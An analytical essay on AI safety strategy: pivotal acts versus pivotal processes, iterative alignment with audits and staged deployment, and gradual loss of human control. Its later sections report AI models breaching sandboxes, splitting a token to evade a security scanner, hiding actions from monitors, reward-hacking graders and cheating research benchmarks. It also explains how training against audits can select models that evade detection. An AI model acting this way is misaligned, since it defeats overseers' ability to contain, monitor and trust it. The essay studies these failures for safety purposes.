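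Yudkowsky argues that "There are no pivotal weak acts." He means that no act meets three conditions at once: an AI too weak to be dangerous can do it, it stops every other AI project, and people can't already do it without AI. If people could end the danger themselves, they would have no reason to wait for a powerful AI. He thinks they can't, because the people they would have to stop are roughly as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could stop them would have to do things its makers could not have worked out, so it would not be weak enough to be safe.

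In symbols, let $S$ be the set of acts that would be sufficient, $c(a)$ the capability an AI needs for act $a$, and $c_{\text{safe}}$ the highest capability at which a misaligned AI is still harmless. The claim is that

$$\min_{a \in S} c(a) > c_{\text{safe}}$$

This makes testing much less useful. Developers can train an AI only on tasks where a mistake is survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over to a far more dangerous task that it has never attempted. They also can't practise the real act repeatedly, because everyone would notice the first attempt.

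Yudkowsky's evidence that weak acts don't exist is that people have looked for one without success and that there is no particular reason to expect one. This isn't proof, but the claim is hard to dismiss because many pleasant-sounding proposals, such as using AI to improve public debate, would do nothing to stop a careless project six months later. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and probably the best-known critic of pivotal acts, quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) and says he thinks it is correct, but he takes it as a reason for no single actor to attempt a pivotal act.

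Critch and Yudkowsky can agree on the inequality but disagree about what to do because the capability required depends on how many people cooperate. A commenter on Critch's work described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would remove the need for the other, but every realistic plan needs some of each. The claim about weak acts is most convincing for a small group that almost nobody supports. If every government that mattered were willing to enforce a ban, the AI might only have to help with monitoring, or might not be needed at all.

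### Choosing the act that needs the least capable AI

If every sufficient act needs a dangerous AI, a project should at least choose the act that needs the least dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls this the principle of minimality. The danger he means is in the AI's thinking, which has little to do with how drastic the plan looks from outside. The project might, for example, build an AI that is superhuman at engineering but knows very little about human minds, and so is worse at manipulating its operators. The programmers might also let the AI search for plans across every field of knowledge only rarely, and only with their approval.

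According to Arbital, the central problem for any proposal to build a deliberately limited AI is to name a pivotal act that requires so few abilities that an AI with only those abilities would be much safer. Making an AI safe is trivial if it doesn't have to achieve anything, and Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

Under this principle, designers may want to leave out a broad understanding of people, but an AI needs that understanding to obey the law, negotiate, and judge what other people would accept. So the easiest act to align may well be a blunt one that many people would hate. Yudkowsky's example was destroying all the world's AI chips. He said he didn't advocate it and meant it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need.

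One participant in the debate proposed a more cooperative version. The project would promise that nobody will predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would also obey the law except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. This version is more attractive, but its proposer admits that it needs an AI that can find good plans within those limits, which is a stronger assumption than MIRI's version makes. The proposer accepts this assumption because they think a full superintelligence may be easier to align than a restricted one. Anyone who disagrees has to choose between an AI that can find a plan other people could tolerate and a more restricted AI that its makers could trust.

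### Critch's case against planning one

Critch published two essays on the subject in 2022. In the first, he argued that intending to carry out a pivotal act does damage long before anyone has an AI capable of it.

The damage starts with hiring, because a project that plans to shut down its competitors by force needs staff who are comfortable with that. These people will tend to distrust other institutions, which will distrust them in return. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and someone who disagrees with the plan starts to look like a potential traitor. The distrust might be justified, since people who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer. Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether one of them will walk out with a copy of the AI. If the project does build a powerful system, everyone involved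 will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

Rivals will react too. People change jobs and talk, so a plan like this is hard to keep secret for years. Other AI companies would fear that the project might destroy their equipment, hurt their staff, or end the world by mistake, which gives them a reason to carry out their own pivotal act first. Critch also worries about the dynamics between AI companies and militaries. He doesn't say why, but a government that learns of a private plan to disable computers on its territory has a strong reason to attack first.

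This objection is independent of whether the act would work. It also applies in a fast takeoff, because the planning and hiring happen beforehand.

Critch's other objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. He accepts that powerful AI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. But he denies that the first project must therefore stop them itself. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to powerful AI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders could then help to bring in regulation. Of the four premises, Critch rejects the third. He agrees that humanity should have some way of shutting down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be in charge of it.

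### Pivotal processes

In his second essay, Critch calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work of reaching a pivotal outcome, a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a distributed network can shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own territory.

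He thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be more practical, since nobody has to hide a drastic plan or recruit people willing to carry it out. He concedes that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the system and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen a blunt example of a pivotal act to be honest about how scary such acts are, and that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was better until it was equally specific. Other commenters objected that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would probably be so complex that the AI could hack it, and that a false alarm could mean attacking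 equipment in a country that never agreed to take part.

This is a fair reply to the example but does little to counter the general idea. Critch set aside whether the immune system would be good enough because he was using it to show that the same outcome can come about in two ways. The harder question for him is who would start the process. As one commenter put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour a pivotal act usually do so because they have given up on persuading governments. Some of them would agree that an act has a low chance of success, but think regulation has a lower one.

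Another commenter argued that a project's plans hardly matter, because an aligned AI could advise the project on whether a pivotal act is a good idea, and a sensible project would listen. Rivals can foresee this, the commenter argued, so the project's earlier intentions shouldn't frighten them. But rivals would have to trust that the AI will be aligned and that its makers will take advice against a plan they have spent years preparing.

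### The worry about a taboo

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, though he had no objection to discussing pivotal processes. If a pivotal act is probably unnecessary but there is a 10% chance that humanity can't survive without one, a stigma would leave people less prepared in the cases where one is needed, because nobody would have compared the options or looked for a less destructive one. He thought that most people who believed a pivotal act was necessary were already unwilling to say so, and that humanity was in danger partly because everyone was trying to sound reasonable instead of stating their real views.

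He also separated two meanings of "safer". A norm against pivotal acts could make it less likely that a careful project causes a disaster, but more likely that someone else's project does. He compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

Bensinger is right that an idea people can't discuss is unlikely to improve. But Critch objected mainly to institutions adopting the intention to perform a pivotal act, and people can discuss the idea openly while asking companies not to plan one. In practice, discussion and planning are hard to separate, because a company's staff read the discussion too.

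The commenter who argued with Bensinger at greatest length thought the stigma often fell on gentle proposals instead, which people on the forums where the debate took place tended to dismiss as naive. The commenter gave planned pivotal acts about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that if the future is saved, there is about the same chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. He proposed that each side publicly take the other's option seriously.

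### Small improvements and safety engineering

Some critics would drop the term altogether. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI safety to nuclear power plant safety. An armed team storming the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented that disaster, but most of a plant's safety comes from layers of defence that stop failures from spreading. Looking for one heroic act may therefore distract people from the measures that contribute most to safety.

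Arbital's guarded definition excludes small measures when each is considered individually. If each one removes 2% of the remaining risk, none is close to pivotal, but about 35 of them together would halve the risk. Bensinger replied that general lessons about complex systems don't show when a situation is an exception, and that advanced AI has no close precedent. He also pointed out that complicated plans have more ways to fail. That's true if every part has to work, but layers of defence are useful because one can fail without the others failing.

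### Do the views share one source?

In his exchange with Bensinger, the critic who gave pivotal acts a 2–5% chance described a package of scenario assumptions. He noticed that people with MIRI-like views expect sudden change on several questions that seem separate. They expect a sharp change when AI becomes truly general, they expect individual systems to jump in ability, and they think that if the world is saved, it will probably be by an equally sharp change for the better. He thought these answers were more correlated than they should be, and suspected a hidden cause, a deep intuition that the space of possible minds is full of jumps. This intuition would influence which arguments people find, even if each argument looks fine on its own.

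Bensinger denied having any such general intuition. His reasons were that general AI is an invention, so at some point it goes from not working to working, and that general intelligence is useful in nearly every field. If these two things make AI a sudden and enormous danger, people will have to act quickly or die, so the need for a pivotal act follows from the other views.

Both explanations imply that the views aren't independent evidence for one another. On the critic's account, the three sudden answers may all come from one intuition. Bensinger's account makes the third a conclusion from the other two, so it would lose most of its support if they were false.

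But the conclusion doesn't follow from his two beliefs alone. Both could be true while governments had already prepared a way to shut down dangerous projects, in which case no project would need to act alone. They could also both be true if several companies reached general AI within weeks of each other, and then no project would be able to act alone.

### How would anyone know in time?

In another discussion, the person who proposed the cooperative version complained that critics usually assume a slow takeoff with many actors and then prefer strategies suited to it, and argued that they should say what a project ought to do if takeoff is fast and one actor can dominate.

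A commenter asked instead what evidence could show beforehand that the world is like that and that the act would work. He could think of two possibilities. A project might have no such evidence, but choose an act that would fail harmlessly if the project were wrong about the world. Or it might rely on clever game theory of the kind that led the mathematician John von Neumann to argue for a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. The commenter worried most about plans that would slightly improve the odds in a fast, one-actor world but do enormous harm in any other.

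Suppose an act raises the chance of survival by $b$ if the world is fast with one dominant actor, and lowers it by $d$ otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of the fast, one-actor world, the act improves the overall odds only when

$$p > \frac{d}{b + d}$$

An act that adds five percentage points in one case and subtracts two in the other is worth trying only if $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. If failure is harmless, $d$ is close to zero and the decision hardly depends on which world the project is in. However, the damage Critch describes comes from the planning, so it lowers $b$ as well as raising $d$. If rivals have spent years racing to prevent the attempt, the fact that the failure itself does no harm isn't enough to justify trying.

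The person who proposed the cooperative version answered that a project doesn't have to know what kind of world it is in, only that its AI is aligned, which it would learn from mathematical theory backed up by experiments. This works if the AI is wise enough to judge the situation and call off a bad plan. But if a project follows the principle of minimality, its AI will understand too little about people and politics to make that judgement, so the operators would have to make it themselves.

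Another reply was that a project able to use AI for a pivotal act must already be in a fast-takeoff world. That ability would be good evidence of a large lead, but it wouldn't show that the lead is permanent or that the rivals are dangerous. A project could also easily be mistaken about having the ability until it tried.

### What survives outside the fast package

Under a slow takeoff, several actors will still become able to build catastrophic AI, and one of them may be careless. A longer takeoff may increase the risk by giving more actors time to catch up. In the earlier example, if the number of capable actors rises from five to twenty, each one's chance of being careless has to fall from 10% to about 2.6% to keep the total risk at 41%. Carelessness might become less likely, since developers would have time to learn from failures and aligned systems may be better products. But somebody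 still has to prevent later dangerous projects, however fast AI develops.

The claim that persuasion and law will be too slow is much weaker under a slow takeoff, because governments would see intermediate systems cause trouble and Critch's demonstrations would have time to work. Someone could still defend the claim, but they would have to argue that governments might fail to respond for political reasons even with more time.

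The claim that the leading project can end the danger by itself is weaker if its rivals are close behind, because they can use AI that is nearly as good to defend themselves or retaliate. Several projects might also attempt conflicting acts. A coalition could still end the danger even if none of its members could do so alone, and an enforceable treaty would be another way to end it.

Takeoff speed and the number of leading projects can also vary independently. If takeoff is slow but one project builds a dominant lead, that project could perhaps act alone, but it would have time to seek public authority first. A state that wants the lead for its own dominance might not do so. If takeoff is fast and several projects reach it together, law is too slow and no project can safely stop the others, so the only good option is an arrangement made beforehand. The case for a pivotal process is strongest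 in this situation, though the process has to be finished before takeoff begins.

The argument for a pivotal act also doesn't depend on how other people's AI would go wrong. Deception matters mostly for the project's own AI, which could pass every test and then reveal its goals during the act. A pivotal act is less suited to proxy failure. In part 1 of Christiano's story, the harmful systems already run companies and public services, so stopping anyone from building new ones would leave the existing ones in place.

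## Iterative alignment and staged deployment

Iterative alignment lets developers practise on each AI system before they build the next, whereas a project that plans a pivotal act can't rehearse it. Developers usually combine this approach with staged deployment, giving a new system to a few people first and widening access as results come in. The largest AI companies mostly work this way, and three of them have published the assumptions behind it.

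### OpenAI's two worlds

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the company's safety strategy on how it expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in one jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If progress is discontinuous in this way, developers can only practise for the jump, so they should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. With continuous progress like this, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Releasing the current system helps because users discover problems and society gets time to adapt.

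OpenAI's example of the older attitude was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI gave some news outlets a demo but held back the full model because it feared misuse, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in those decisions and objected to this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was incremental, that OpenAI shared lessons at each step, and that none of it depended on expecting a jump. He worried that the new account would make caution look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

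If Brundage is right, staged release lets developers learn from each stage when progress is continuous, and limits how many people a surprising system can hurt when it is not. A developer who is unsure about takeoff can therefore adopt it without settling the question. Belief in continuity matters later, when the developer has to decide whether good results at one stage justify moving to the next.

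The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, and interprets the GPT-2 episode much as Brundage does. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, before anyone knew what people would do with it. The model turned out to be harmless, but the staged release let OpenAI check this while it could still withdraw the model. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public, so a developer can experiment more with a model that runs only on its own servers. In thezvi's view, iterative deployment works only if developers also use it to learn when to stop.

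Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this describes OpenAI, whose new systems may differ a lot from the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. OpenAI had partly anticipated this concern and suggested that riskier models could be tested in secure settings or restricted to trusted users, or that it could release the AI's outputs but not the AI itself.

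### Bumpers

The AI company Anthropic has described the repair process in more detail. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early AGI, meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some important fields, and it goes as follows:

1. Take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further, with standard methods, to be helpful, honest and harmless.
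2. Audit it at several points during this training, using many methods at once. Auditors might examine its internal workings or prompt it to step out of its usual role as an assistant.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, look for the cause. This could mean reading through the training data, testing earlier versions of the model or running small experiments.
4. Rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
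5. Repeat until the audits find nothing. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and explain as clearly as possible why alignment looks intractable.
6. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new warning signs appear.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. Partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the way the tasks were graded. Changes to the training only partially fixed this.

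The plan depends on the hypothesis that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of repeats and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of either part. It thinks that known techniques can probably detect dangerous misalignment in time, and that standard training can succeed without any deep breakthrough, though such training can also fail. It also expects alignment theory to come too late, which it takes as a reason to get better at trial and error. MIRI took much the same view as a reason to halt AI development.

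The evidence that testing can detect misalignment is mixed. Anthropic knew of essentially no case of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weak evidence, because nobody would know about a case that everybody missed. An auditing trial provides better evidence, because several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that were hard to see from its ordinary behaviour. Anthropic also wants researchers to try to build a misaligned model that survives every audit. Success would show that the audits need work, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers will have tried few of the many possible misaligned models.

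### What Google DeepMind means by continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach. The first is that the leading AI systems will keep coming from the current paradigm, in which learning and search use growing amounts of computation and data. The second is that their abilities won't stop at the human level. The third is that nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. The fourth is that AI that does research could speed up AI progress, which would produce AI that is even better at research. The fifth is that progress will be approximately continuous.

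The last assumption is that general capabilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data. Shah and colleagues don't assume the same about calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one month, capabilities might leap during that month but not relative to the research that went into them, so the assumption could still hold. A fast takeoff can therefore be continuous in the sense that Google DeepMind needs.

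Iterative alignment can keep pace with accelerating AI development only if safety work speeds up as well. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work, since people alone would have very little time to notice problems and react.

These strategies can also work despite some surprises, as long as the surprises aren't too large, frequent or general. A model shouldn't go from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. If it suddenly improves at one narrow skill, its other skills will probably limit what it can do in practice.

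The assumption that the current paradigm will continue could fail in two ways. If current methods stop producing progress, much of the safety research becomes irrelevant, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm replaces them, Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. Byrnes expects a new paradigm, so he disagrees with Google DeepMind about whether anything learned from today's models will apply to the dangerous ones.

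### Three conditions

This strategy can prevent a takeover only if failures become visible before they are irreversible. Staged deployment helps because a system with few users and little access usually does less damage when it fails. But a deceptive system might hide its failures, and after a large jump in capability, the first visible failure might be the catastrophe.

The lessons from one system also have to transfer to the next. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. A fix that nobody fully understands may still transfer, but without that understanding, nobody can predict when it will stop transferring.

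Finally, fixes have to arrive in time. Suppose that capabilities double every four months, and that developers need six months to diagnose a failure, find a fix and test it. If repair takes $r$ months and capabilities double every $d$ months, then by the time the fix is ready, the best systems have improved by a factor of

$$2^{r/d} = 2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

The systems that now need the fix are about 2.8 times as capable as the one it was made for. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to two months and fixes still take six months, that factor rises to 8. If fixes also become twice as fast, it stays at 2.8. This is why Google DeepMind does not need a limit on how fast capabilities grow in calendar time, as long as safety research keeps pace.

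A 2.8-fold capability gap does no harm if the fix still works on the more capable system, so a developer whose fixes are very robust can take longer to make them. The number of failures also matters. If each doubling brings one new serious failure, six will appear in two years, and a single team can repair at most four in that time. A second team would clear the backlog, but each repair would still take six months.

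Developers could stop improving the system until the fix is ready. In this example, if a company pauses for one month while its rivals continue, their systems end up about 19% more capable than its own. After a six-month pause, they are 2.8 times as capable. A company can therefore pause alone for a short repair but may need its rivals to pause too for a long one, which is one motive for calls to slow down together.

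### Training away the visible failures

Developers can only correct failures they notice. If they retrain a model until it stops failing their tests, they may end up with a model that is merely good at passing them. Anthropic concedes that its own plan has this problem, since each round of auditing and retraining slightly favors models whose failures the audits miss.

How serious this is depends on how hard alignment is to begin with. Let $a$ be the chance that one training attempt produces an aligned model, and $m$ the chance that a misaligned model passes the audits. If aligned models always pass, and developers retrain until something passes, then

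$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-a)\,m}{a + (1-a)\,m}$$

Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models, so $m$ is 10%. If half of all training attempts produce aligned models, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only 5% of attempts do, the chance is about 66%. Passing the audits is therefore much less reassuring if alignment is hard to achieve.

The number of failed attempts is evidence of whether developers are in the easy world or the hard one. They need fewer than two attempts on average in the easy world and about seven in the hard one, so a pass after a long run of failures should worry them more than a pass on the first try.

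This calculation assumes each attempt is a fresh start, so extra attempts don't themselves make the surviving model worse. In practice they might, because a correction can teach the model to avoid detection without changing its goals, which makes later audits less effective. If $m$ rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of misalignment in the easy world goes from 9% to 33%. This is why step 3 includes looking for the cause of a failure instead of just training against the symptom.

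Anthropic's main reply is that developers should use many different audits. Six independent audits that each catch half of misaligned models would together miss 1 in 64, which brings the 66% down to about 23%. Anthropic thinks developers with half a dozen excellent audits might run the loop thousands of times without doing much damage to the audits, but with only two or three, a handful of repeats could be too many.

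These numbers depend on the audits being independent. A model that could reliably tell a test from real use might use that ability to pass all six. Anthropic answers that such a model would also have to keep its intentions out of both its internal representations and its written reasoning, while being not much smarter than the people checking it. That sounds difficult for a system at roughly human level, but the argument is much less reassuring for more capable systems, as Anthropic accepts.

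Shah and colleagues also suggest being wary of training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor flags. Keeping some tests out of training helps for the same reason, but some pressure to hide the behaviour remains because developers still use those tests to decide which models to keep.

Some writers on takeover scenarios call alignment "hackable" to the extent that short-term fixes of this kind work. If alignment is hackable at every level of capability, iteration succeeds. If it isn't hackable at all, early systems will fail repeatedly in ways that nobody can fix, which may persuade people to stop. The worst case may be that fixes work well until systems become very capable and then stop working, because by then people have gained confidence and given the systems a lot of power.

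Success in aligning today's models is consistent with both the best-case and worst-case scenarios. A developer who has fixed every failure so far has learned that ad hoc fixes work at current capability levels, but little about how far beyond those levels they will keep working.

### The step where methods may fail

Soares has argued that most alignment research neglects the step that matters most. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise very widely, and that its alignment will not generalise equally well. He calls this the sharp left turn, and he thinks it will probably break many of the alignment properties the system had before. A developer could then repair a hundred failures before the turn and still be unprepared for what comes after it. (The stronger claim that people get only one real attempt is central to the case for an international halt.)

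The version thezvi defends is less dramatic. He thinks several plausible jumps have already happened, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He thinks a future jump will probably disable safeguards and make their failure more dangerous at the same time, because greater capability can cause both.

Google DeepMind would reply that progress has been fairly smooth relative to its inputs, so developers can extrapolate over the next few steps without preparing for arbitrarily powerful AI. This is a good answer to the claim that capabilities will jump, but Soares's claim is also about alignment. A safeguard can fail suddenly even if capabilities grow smoothly. For example, a monitor might work on every model too weak to notice it and fail on the first one that notices it.

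Anthropic expects the key assumptions behind its iterative loop to start failing once systems are well beyond human level at reasoning. It hopes that by then, aligned AI systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety work, so the bumpers only have to last until that point. This makes the plan more realistic, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to those systems, which would have to be both capable and trustworthy enough to solve it.

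Even if developers can prevent a misaligned AI from causing direct harm, they may not be able to trust its work. Shah and colleagues plan to train an aligned model and, as a second line of defence, to contain it in case the training failed. They point out that only the first defence allows each generation of AI to align the next. A contained but misaligned model could sabotage research that is hard to check, or not try very hard.

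A few researchers address Soares's problem more directly. They write down algorithms meant to work even at that step, then search for cases where the algorithms would fail. This is also trial and error, but on paper, so the errors do no harm. However, a method that succeeds on paper may never apply to a real system, a weakness Dewey also saw in agent foundations.

### OpenAI's year of pauses

The method got a harder test in 2026 than it had with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some of its staff use a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it also did things that none of OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught.

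In one case, the model's task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's rules required submitting them to a public website. The model's sandbox, the sealed-off environment it worked in, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then submitted its results. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, which kept the scanner from detecting the full token.

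OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long tasks, which it had done poorly. It also built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each seem acceptable can lead to a result that isn't. OpenAI then re-ran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By July 20, limited access had been restored for several weeks without a serious incident.

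This case closely follows the loop, and it met the first condition because the failures appeared while few people had access and OpenAI could still stop. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission but couldn't fully undo the leak, since other participants had already seen the submission and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did no harm in this case because what got out was a useful trick for training models.

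The evidence that the lessons transferred is weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards mostly on the kinds of incident it had built them from, and it was reporting on its own work. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to shut down on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The model had also been open about getting round the scanner, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the same process would catch a model that hid its actions.

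More pauses followed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During this pause, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access, and resumed training on October 1.

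Competition makes stopping in step 5 harder than any other part of the plan, so a leading company's decision to stop more than once counts in the strategy's favour. However, the pauses were short, like the easy ones in the earlier example, and don't show that a company would stop for a year if fixing a failure took that long. The September incident also came only weeks after the August pause. It may have had a quite different cause, since a configuration error is a human mistake. But if containment keeps failing for new reasons, fixing each one in turn may not be enough.

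Outside reviewers have also found problems that OpenAI had missed. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A vulnerability in monitoring is worse than most others because it can prevent developers from noticing failures at all. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has also gone back through its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident in July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so evidently some failures were found only when somebody looked for them afterwards.

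### Automating the repairs

Fixes would be more likely to arrive in time if AI systems could develop them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is motivated by the concern that models already help build their successors, while it is unclear whether they can speed up alignment research as much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck because there are more promising ideas than people to try them. They had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

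In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and shared the score with the others before trying again. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data.

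The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. On a benchmark where a perfect model gets 1,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

so a method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes lopsided results. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities.

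For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations used as a further check. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck pushed it upwards. Even so, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher.

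Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. Others hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. The true rate may be higher, since the figure includes only the cheating that monitoring caught.

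These results support the strategy for failures that people already know how to measure. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and replacing "reliably" with "well-characterized" improved it. Anthropic notes in its summary that the simulated conversations are only a proxy for real misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks. Developers do a great deal of such training, so they would have to redo any fix that wore off, perhaps repeatedly.

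For the failures in OpenAI's July report, the slow part was noticing them and working out how to test for them. Suppose developers spend four months of the six-month repair on those two jobs and two months finding the fix. If agents cut the two months to a few days, the whole repair gets only about a third shorter, and the best systems still double in capability before it is ready, instead of growing 2.8 times. Automating the other four months of work would help more, but developers would have to trust AI judgement about what counts as a failure, where mistakes are hardest to check.

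### Failures that no test reports

A developer who repairs only what benchmarks detect could also contribute to a slow takeover without deception, as in part 1 of Christiano's story. Somebody has to notice that a measure no longer matches what people want before iteration can fix it, even though proxy failures look like the easiest kind to fix because the systems aren't hiding anything. A good test may be enough to detect sycophancy, but evidence about the health of a city or a legal system might take decades to emerge and come mostly from institutions that use AI themselves.

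Iterative alignment is harder when there are many developers. Each can run its own loop, and they can share what they learn, as Anthropic recommends. But a developer that skips the loop can still deploy a dangerous system, and a company that finds a flaw can't make its competitors' customers stop using products with the same flaw. Once businesses and governments depend on these systems, repairing them also requires someone with the authority to take them out of use.

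## Institutional reform against gradual loss of human control

A court, a regulator, a legislature or a company's board usually has the authority to take a flawed AI system out of use. Advocates of institutional reform want to keep those bodies acting for people, because they think competition could push people into giving up control even if no AI tries to seize it.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes one way humans could gradually lose control. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and software companies turn it into an assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other.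 Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, nearly all their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

Each company more or less maximises production in its industry. Goods become very cheap, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. Regulators lose track because the companies have stopped using slow human-run banks, whose records auditors could follow. Courts can't help much because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

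Critch then varies the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries offer looser rules and boom, and the stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind about the restaurant than one member's.

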